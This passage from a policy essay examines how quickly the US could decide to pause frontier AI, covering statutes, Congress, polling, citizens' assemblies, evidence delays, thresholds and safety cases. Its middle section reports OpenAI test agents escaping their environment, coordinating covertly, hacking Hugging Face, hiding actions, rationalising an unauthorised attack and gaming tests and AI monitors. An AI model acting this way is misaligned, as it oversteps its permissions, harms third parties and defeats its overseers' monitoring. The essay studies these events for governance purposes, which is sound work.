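That would be a large change but not a pause in development, because the power Amodei describes applies to deployment. Unless the law counted a company's internal use as deployment, a developer could keep a model unreleased and use it to build the next one.

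One reply to Amodei is that slow decisions protect people. He partly concedes this, since governments have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them hastily. The letter of 12 June, which arrived days after his essay, supports the objection. The White House's former AI adviser David Sacks said a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. No hearing settled the dispute before the models became unavailable. The Center for American Progress warns that under such a system a president could secretly block one company's model and approve one from a rival in which his family had invested. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, also criticises the June executive order for relying on broad discretion and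 bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

This objection is strong when speed comes from one official's discretion, but weaker when it comes from preparation. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build strong regulators in advance and give them flexible powers and the information they need to act decisively. According to the paper, taxpayers would bear most of the cost and AI companies very little. Legislators would still argue about when to stop a company, but they would have that argument before an emergency.

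The other reply is that the government already has enough power. The AI Futures Project thinks the government "could already require US companies to pace frontier AI development today" with little set-up time. Trump said in September that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" If they are right, enacting a decision takes almost no time, and only detection, deliberation and enforcement add to the total.

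### Whether a US statute allows a pause

No federal statute explicitly authorizes the government to halt the training of AI models. In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that existing law could not support a full system for licensing the creation and release of frontier models, but it examined laws that might support part of such a system.

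The most powerful candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In theory, the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order the others to put different work ahead of frontier models. The institute called this an unprecedentedly aggressive reading. The act was written to increase production, not restrict it, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI*, from the conservative think tank AEI, finds no clear provision for a pause in the act or in the president's emergency powers. The allocation power also needs regular renewal, and the legal site Lawfare reported an extension only through September 2026.

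Section 708 of the same act gets less attention but fits better. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who carry them out a defence against antitrust suits. The institute lists agreements to pause or pace larger training runs among the section's possible uses. The chief executives who called in September for a slower pace could work together under such an agreement without waiting for Congress. But it would bind only the companies that joined, and the president would have to approve it.

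Export controls led to the withdrawal of two models in June, but their legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable sees neither its weights nor its source code, and the Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, although the order covered every foreign national. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on such grounds. Even if the order is lawful, export law doesn't forbid American citizens to train a stronger model in the United States. A strict order could still slow a laboratory badly by denying its foreign researchers access to the models.

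Sanctions law looks weaker still, because it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan also notes that in *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the emergency statute behind the sanctions did not authorise tariffs.

The reader estimates that a new statute would need four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, including a year or two for public comment. That would take up nearly all of the window for deciding, or exceed it. The estimate seems high, because Congress can write a prohibition directly into a statute, and agencies can skip public comment if they have good cause. Companies would also sue. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines likely challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law, and concludes that careful drafting can overcome them.

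The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would fill the gap most directly by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

Until Congress passes something similar, whether companies comply matters more in the short run than the law does. Anthropic obeyed an order within hours even though scholars consider it legally shaky, and OpenAI limited a launch after only a request. A determined president could probably interrupt frontier development for some weeks before a court ruled. If a pause lasted several years, the companies would have far more reason to sue, and the government would need a statute.

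### Washington after the midterms

Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its edge over China. He said companies were free to slow down if they wanted to.

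That is roughly the policy. Later that month, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary for now, but it leaves room for later regulation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the furthest-reaching alternative, a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The ban would also cover systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Many models can already deceive people in tests, so the courts or the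 new department would have to decide how much deception would bring a model under the ban.

Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, winning at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and William Lawrence, who campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause.

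These majorities are too small to enact a contested bill over a veto without Republican votes. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Without those votes, and unless Trump changes his mind, a statute would have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, 25 months after December 2026. If the law then took as long as SB 53, it would bind companies about 37 months after December 2026.

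How quickly the United States can decide therefore depends heavily on one man's opinion. He could get a model withdrawn in an afternoon, but if he doesn't want to act, the country may need more than two years to pass a law.

Legislators who agree that something must be done disagree about what to do. Incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is revising it to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. A stronger bill with fewer Republican supporters would be easier for Trump to veto. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers child protection, electricity costs and intellectual property.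 That approach might produce a law, but the law would not affect the pace of frontier development.

There are reasons to expect more from Congress. More than two dozen House members have joined a cross-party AI safety caucus. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she saw real potential for a deal in the next Congress (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The article also describes a new seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

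### Whether public concern amounts to a mandate

An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". An exit poll at the midterms found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

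Each result supports a narrower claim than campaigners would like. People who say that AI is developing too fast have not said whether a government should slow it, for how long, or what they would give up for it. The exit poll question combined AI and data centres, so the result includes both people angry about electricity bills and people afraid of superintelligence. It also doesn't show which way AI influenced the vote. A ballot measure against a data centre only decides what gets built nearby, so the developer can still train the same model elsewhere.

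Survey questions are more informative when they state a tradeoff. In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That is strong support for accepting some delay, but the question didn't mention a halt, a lead for China or any loss of income, and support would probably fall if it did.

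Voters have given Congress good reason to regulate AI, though the form of regulation is still unclear, as Lau and colleagues note. Voters haven't authorised a pause in particular, since no national party ran on one and few candidates explained its possible downsides. They haven't authorised the present speed of development either. Continuing needs no mandate only because it is the default, and polling suggests voters would be unlikely to give it one.

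### Who counts as society

A legislature has the best claim to decide for a country, because voters can remove its members and courts enforce its laws. But it answers only to its own electorate. If frontier AI is as dangerous as many of its developers say, Congress is also deciding for people in Lagos and Jakarta who can't vote in American elections.

A referendum would give citizens a direct say, but the United States has no national referendum. A state can hold one, as the data-centre measures show, though it can't decide what happens beyond its borders. A referendum also needs a question with few possible answers, such as "Should training above this level stop for two years?" A system of thresholds and audits would involve too many choices for a ballot paper.

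In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Hélène Landemore proposes involving many more people in the decision. Landemore is a political theorist who helped develop citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a question, hear experts and make recommendations. Her essay begins with a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers that called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. She observes that the statement mentions society once, as a beneficiary.

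She would prefer in-person assemblies around the world but doubts there is time, so she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds. In the first, AI companies would use the chatbots people already have to ask hundreds of millions of them what they want the technology to do and what it should never do. A draft statement of principles could be ready within months. In the second, people would debate the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and end in a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

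Parts of this have worked on a smaller scale. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, and in 2022 Meta ran online deliberations with almost 6,500 people in 32 countries. But the companies were free to ignore the opinions they gathered.

Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that models can distort what people tell them. The companies whose work might be halted would also have a conflict of interest, because they would collect the answers and run the models that summarise them. The sample would leave out people who avoid AI because they object to it, and they might be the most likely to vote for a halt. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues more generally that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. The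 Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers rely too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics through which people already act together.

The slower tier also has a time problem. Ireland's citizens' assembly first met in October 2016 and recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. After a referendum, the new law took effect in January 2019, about 27 months after that first meeting. France's climate convention first met in October 2019 and led to a law 22 months later, which adopted many of its proposals only in weakened form. An assembly improves deliberation, but its proposals still have to be enacted and enforced. Landemore expects her global statement to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.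 The Declaration took decades to gain that influence.

An assembly could still be useful if it answered a question that legislators need settled in advance, such as how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for faster medical progress. Ordinary people are as qualified as anyone to answer that, but they are much less able to judge whether a particular model has reached a dangerous capability. Xiyue (2026) rightly treats the choice of question as central in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*.

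Companies decide fastest. OpenAI has paused training runs within days of finding a problem, and no legislature can act that quickly. But a company sets its own standard of acceptable risk and can resume when it likes. Casar objects that no other industry works this way.

The United States and China could make the decision together, since most frontier developers work in one or the other. An agreement would cover far more of the world's AI training than any national law, but only a few officials would negotiate it. Landemore objects that the question of what AI is for cannot be answered in Washington or Beijing alone. She is right about that long-term question, but a temporary halt is easier to justify because it leaves the question open for others to answer.

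The same reasoning suggests how one country could act quickly and still get consent. An official could order a short halt, stating the evidence for it, and the order would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it by a fixed date. The Center for American Progress recommends a similar arrangement, in which the executive could temporarily restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Legislators could still let the order lapse and development resume, but this time they would have to make that choice.

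## How evidence arrives, and why it may arrive late

An official who orders a halt has to state the evidence for it, and most of that evidence begins as test results and logs inside a few companies. People outside those companies see less of it, and they see it later. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. The agents had first reached the internet without permission eight weeks before the public learned of the attack, and OpenAI had connected them to it only one day before.

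### From a company's logs to the public

| Form of evidence | Who sees it | When | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests and logs | Company staff | At once, if someone looks | Links between things that different teams noticed |
| Outside evaluation | Researchers the company invites | Weeks or months later | Anything beyond the agreed scope |
| System card | Everyone | Usually when the model is released | Models the company keeps for its own use |
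| Incident | Sometimes the victim before the developer | Days or months after the harm | Whose model did it, and why |
| Inquiry | Investigators, then the public | Weeks or months after the incident | Whatever the investigators lack the time or authority to examine |

Access doesn't guarantee understanding, even at the top of the table. The logs are too long for people to read in full, and two teams that each notice something odd may never tell each other. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have incentives to withhold important information and that the pace of development can push them to prioritize speed over managing risk.

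A different weakness of system cards is that a company may already be using a stronger model when it publishes one. This is one reason METR, which also saw scores for unreleased models, reported a larger acceleration at Anthropic in October than the company's system card had in September.

International assessments are slower still. The last two editions of the report by Bengio and colleagues came out thirteen months apart. If the next edition comes out after the same interval, it will cover the incidents of summer 2026 more than six months after they happened.

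### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to decide which safeguards they need. It runs these tests in closed environments, with weaker safeguards than its public models have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running a research model that the company never meant to release found ways to leave messages for one another, reach the internet and break into other companies' systems. OpenAI attributes most of the activity in the incident to this model. The agents were mostly looking for answers to test problems. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed were among those 198.

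One of the companies the agents broke into was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The table counts days from the agents' first unauthorised internet access.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet without permission | 0 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 40 |
| 9–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | 44–48 |
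| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents | 51 |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 56 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 92 |

The dates of the attack come from Fortune (2026). OpenAI's later timeline puts the first break-in at Hugging Face's own servers on 11 July, after two days of preparation elsewhere.

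Hugging Face disclosed the attack within about a week of its start. The longer delay was at OpenAI, where an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The managers who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They removed the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected system and let testing resume, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

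OpenAI learned of its own role in the Hugging Face attack partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a conference talk that OpenAI gave in August. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether OpenAI was among the victims. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and was told they had already been cancelled because the attacker had used them.

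The public account also grew for weeks, so anyone who judged the incident by the first notice would have thought it much smaller than it was. As Dubach notes on his technology blog, Hugging Face's first notice described access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and a technical reconstruction followed on 27 July. By late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

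### What the outside investigators could see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account from outside OpenAI. Three researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research wrote it, working under conditions that OpenAI set. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, said their view of the incident changed a lot over those days, and that they didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

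Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to 7–13 July. The investigators therefore could not examine what happened on 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, considers that incident arguably more important than what they did examine. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months, but in less depth.

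OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone, and its spokesperson fairly called the collaboration an important precedent. But an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. METR and Redwood acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outside safety experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect.

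### How long detection takes

The public was unusually likely to learn of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and announced it. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that on 18 September Google announced that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May. The public therefore learned of these attacks 110 to 140 days after they happened, though Google itself may not have known about them for part of that time.

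If detection takes three to four months, it would use up a quarter to a third of a 12-month decision window, but less than a tenth of a four-and-a-half-year window. If the leading time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2 in that time, before the argument over what to do had properly begun.

Two cases can't establish a typical delay. They probably make it look too short, since nobody can count the incidents that companies haven't yet found or disclosed, and those include the longest delays.

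### Why a good test result can be weak evidence

If incidents come to light late, tests before release matter more. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. They also found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

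Suppose p is the chance that a model is dangerous, r the chance that a dangerous model passes a test, and s the chance that a safe one passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

P(dangerous | pass) = rp / (rp + s(1 − p))

Tests that models can recognise are much better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 7%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%, but a failure still raises it to 50%.

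The Hugging Face incident offers direct evidence that models reason about how people test them. Some agents read the published paper and code for the test and concluded that the right answer would not be enough to pass, so they were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found it. They were wrong, because OpenAI had used a simpler grading method, and the extra attacks gained them nothing.

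Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they can do together. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work separately, but once they could exchange messages, they pooled their discoveries and computing power. The company concluded that this took them well beyond what any single agent might achieve, so testing each agent alone would not have measured the ability that caused the harm.

Developers also rely on the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models produce before they act. In this case, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then looked for reasons to continue. When OpenAI searched its records afterwards, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. This evidence was in the logs before the attack, but OpenAI understood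 it only afterwards, using monitoring software that it had improved with hindsight to detect these behaviours.

This window may provide less evidence in future. METR's team used AI models to help read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. The Indian Express reports that the agents' private vocabulary confused these models and that their arguments often persuaded the models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous". Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A clean record could mean that a model behaves well, or that training has taught it to leave fewer traces.

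Finally, a test before public release comes too late to prevent harm a model has already done inside the company. The model behind most of the attack never had a release date, so a law that requires testing only before release would not have applied to it.

### The evidence dilemma

When evidence is late and partial, governments face what the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", as the report's summary puts it. The introduction goes further and says early measures might be "ineffective or even harmful". But harm could also occur while governments wait for proof. The report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't suggest which mistake is worse.

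Deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence is harder for some risks than for others. Some researchers consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security, which people can already observe. For risks from future capabilities, researchers depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A pause is mostly a response to these future risks, so its supporters have to argue from weaker evidence.

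Companies have already acted on inconclusive evidence. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a halt would be far more disruptive than extra safeguards, and a society could reasonably ask for more evidence before halting development.

The dilemma also overlooks how much of the evidence depends on rules, not just on how long a government waits. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, said he could not be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Federal law doesn't require them to report, but California and some other states require developers to report certain incidents. A duty to report, or to admit investigators, would be a modest burden if the danger turned out to be small and would bring better evidence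 sooner if it turned out to be serious, so neither side of the dilemma is a strong argument against it.

### Irving's argument

Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he writes that he believes there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, because it reflects fundamental disagreements about the future and safety of AI. He wants a pause now because he doesn't expect anyone to settle those disagreements until it is too late to change course.

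The argument depends on a gap between the systems researchers can study and the systems they worry about. A model may behave well only because it is too weak to escape human control, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger model would behave. Observing the stronger model would provide better evidence, but if it behaves badly, people may no longer be able to act on what they learn.

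The summer's events count partly against the worry that evidence will arrive too late, because they show that important evidence can arrive while people are still in charge. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI system could kill everyone if it were skilled at hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. OpenAI's agents showed a good deal of skill at hacking and at planning and coordinating with each other, and METR's investigation found that they had covered up some of their actions. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control.

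In remarks relayed by Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Ukrainian news report, Irving says he doesn't expect the chance of disaster to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before the outcome is known. Moving from 50% to 10% takes evidence that is nine times as likely if the future is safe as if it is not. That is strong evidence, and even a fall to 15% could reasonably change a legislature's mind. But if Irving is right, a government that wanted the risk below 1% before it allowed stronger models wouldn't get the evidence it needed in time, because starting from 50%, that evidence would have to be more than 99 times as likely in the safe case.

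The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to treating such numbers as knowledge. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites two of the forecasts she discusses. Nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a larger group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Véliz concludes that predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless", though the different events and dates explain some of the gap.

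Irving would accept much of that but disagree about what follows, because Véliz thinks the low forecasts are probably closer to the truth. If forecasts are poor evidence about the world, though, they can't support confidence in a low number either. Her objection justifies giving Irving's 50% little weight, but it only weakly supports continuing frontier AI development.

Uncertainty alone isn't enough to support Irving's case for a pause. If only stronger systems can answer the important questions, a pause postpones the answers as well as the danger. The extra time is useful if researchers can make progress without those systems, by studying existing models, developing theory or building better controls, or if governments use it to prepare. Irving is more confident about the timing than about the questions. Asked by 80,000 Hours when to slow down, he answered "Now", and said it was a mistake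 to try to fix the exact moment.

### Learning from models in use

The main alternative to Irving's view is that people learn about a technology by using it. Millions of users try things no test designer would think of. Millar recounts that in September Anthropic described how people had got past its safeguards to carry out or attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development. The evaluation gap strengthens this view, because if tests predict real behaviour poorly, only real use can correct them.

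This is a good argument for keeping models in use while watching them closely, but a weaker one for training stronger models. People could keep learning from existing models during a pause. They would learn less about the next generation, but the argument for training it depends on danger growing gradually enough for each generation to provide warning of the next.

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes that assumption. A chimpanzee's brain is much like a human's but about a quarter of the size, and someone looking only at the brains could not easily tell which species would walk on the moon. Similarly, AI systems might cross a critical threshold without any obvious sign, perhaps once they can automate all AI research, and humans could quietly lose control inside a laboratory.

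The comparison shows that a smooth change in the cause can produce a very large change in the effect, but not that warnings will be absent. OpenAI's agents gave one before they could do anything catastrophic. But for nearly two months the warning was quiet in just the way the essay describes, and it became public because the agents attacked a company that noticed.

### Whether a warning prompts action

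Many people who fear AI hope that a limited accident will prompt governments to act while they still can. For that to work, the accident has to be survivable but large enough to notice. Someone then has to trace it to an AI system, disclose it, and persuade officials that it points to a greater danger, early enough for them to respond.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that politicians would still respond to a warning. Its author had always assumed they would, but now worries that different political groups live in separate information environments and no longer see the same events. Trump called AI warnings a "hoax" two months after the attack, which fits that worry.

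The summer incidents changed companies' behaviour most. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The company locked away the model responsible, delayed some large training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put much more compute into monitoring its models' reasoning. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models in the following weeks, and Google and OpenAI announced further cases in September. The first disclosure may have prompted the others to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to report what they already knew.

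The incidents also gave politicians a concrete example. Subramanyam called the attack a potential catalyst for legislation and asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. But the FRONTIER Act, which he already co-sponsored and which predated the attack, had still not passed in December. The White House accord in September was voluntary. Five months after the attack, Congress had not required AI developers to report such incidents or give investigators access.

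## What evidence would justify going ahead

People can't use evidence about a model to decide whether to train a stronger one until they have settled what the evidence must show and what happens if it falls short. When the evidence is poor, the default usually determines the outcome.

### The burden of proof

A society can require developers to show that a stronger model would be safe enough, or require objectors to show that it would be too dangerous. With good evidence, both rules lead to the same decision. Suppose the society accepts at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. If careful estimates range from 0.1% to 0.5%, development continues under either rule, and if they range from 5% to 20%, it stops under either. But if they range from 0.4% to 30%, about as far apart as the two forecasts that Véliz discusses, neither side can prove its case. Development then stops under the first rule and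 continues under the second.

American law has placed the burden of proof sometimes on companies and sometimes on regulators. Since 1938, companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent ten years building its case against asbestos, but a federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Frontier training in the United States is treated as asbestos was, in that companies may go ahead unless someone establishes a reason to stop them.

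The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold most of the evidence. If objectors have to prove danger, a company can protect its freedom to train by testing less and publishing less. Developers also collect the profits, while everyone would suffer from an irreversible catastrophe. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose technology is harmless in every use, and a regulator that demanded such proof would block benefits such as new medicines along with the danger. That is mainly a reason to set a standard developers can meet, as drug regulators do when they require specified trials and approve drugs with known side effects.

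Many proposals leave the burden of proof with objectors while models are weak and move it to developers once models reach a threshold set in advance.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure and argues that each kind serves a different purpose. The table also includes safety cases, which test an argument instead of a single quantity.

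| Test | What it measures | Who usually judges | What follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computation used in training | The developer, with checks by a regulator | Closer scrutiny | Misses other sources of capability |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do in tests | The developer | Stronger safeguards | Tests can miss abilities |
| Risk threshold | Estimated probability and severity of harm | A regulator or outside assessors | Permission or refusal | Estimates are unreliable |
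| Safety case | Strength of the argument that a stated use is safe enough | A regulator or outside assessors | Permission for that use | The developer selects the evidence |

A compute threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, at which developers take on extra duties. But methods improve. If developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model just below the threshold is as capable as one that once needed eight times as much. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter,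 to find models that deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds track danger more closely. A developer tests whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, the developer may continue once it has added stronger safeguards. Some researchers reserve the term "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so a company whose model crosses one has to stop and cannot release the model.

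A risk threshold limits the harm itself. It might state that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider this the ideal test in theory but too unreliable to decide cases on its own. They suggest that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 groups a year try to use a model to build a biological weapon. One in ten gets past the safeguards, and the model raises those groups' chance of success by five percentage points. The model adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the society accepts no more than 0.01, a model that gives this much help needs safeguards that only one group in a hundred can get past. With this calculation, a society that has decided how much harm to accept can work out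 which ability to test for and what safeguard to require, though every number is open to dispute.

Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a result and then decide that it was acceptable all along. But it rewards whoever produces the lowest risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators, not companies, are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the level.

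Experts broadly share this preference for several kinds of threshold. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should announce when a model exceeds one. They were divided over the role of training compute and how to justify setting a threshold at a particular level. They also didn't agree on what else a company should do after crossing a threshold, the question that matters most for a decision to continue. The survey may overstate support for thresholds in general, because it never directly asked whether they were appropriate.

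### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, such as "this model will not cause a major cyberattack when paying customers use it", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a frontier model, the main claim usually depends on one of three arguments: that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds as models improve.

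A safety case applies to a stated use, so an assessor can approve one use and refuse another. The AI Futures Project prefers this approach to uniform limits on compute because it rewards companies for reducing risk. A company could win approval by choosing a less efficient design that is easier for people to monitor, or by naming in advance the person who would withdraw a misbehaving model.

The group also lists ways it could go wrong. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A government could punish a company it disliked with a biased judgement, and nobody could prove the bias, because such judgements are harder to check than a company's use of compute. Assessors who look at the next few months might neglect research that becomes useful only later.

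Safety cases in older industries have failed for a simpler reason. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the type had been completed the year before. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about the sixth.

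### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project describes one way a government could set a risk threshold. Independent assessors with an employee's level of access would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a monthly limit. The group supposes that its 18-month takeoff at full speed would carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that with the limit in place the United States could reduce that chance to around 40% while staying ahead of China.

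If each of n companies runs a risk r every month for m months, the total risk is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. At a monthly risk of 1% per company, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, close to the group's 40%. This formula treats each month's risk as independent. If safety methods are instead equally likely to eliminate the risk at every company or leave a 2% monthly risk at every company, the average monthly risk still starts at 1%, but the total is about 33%.

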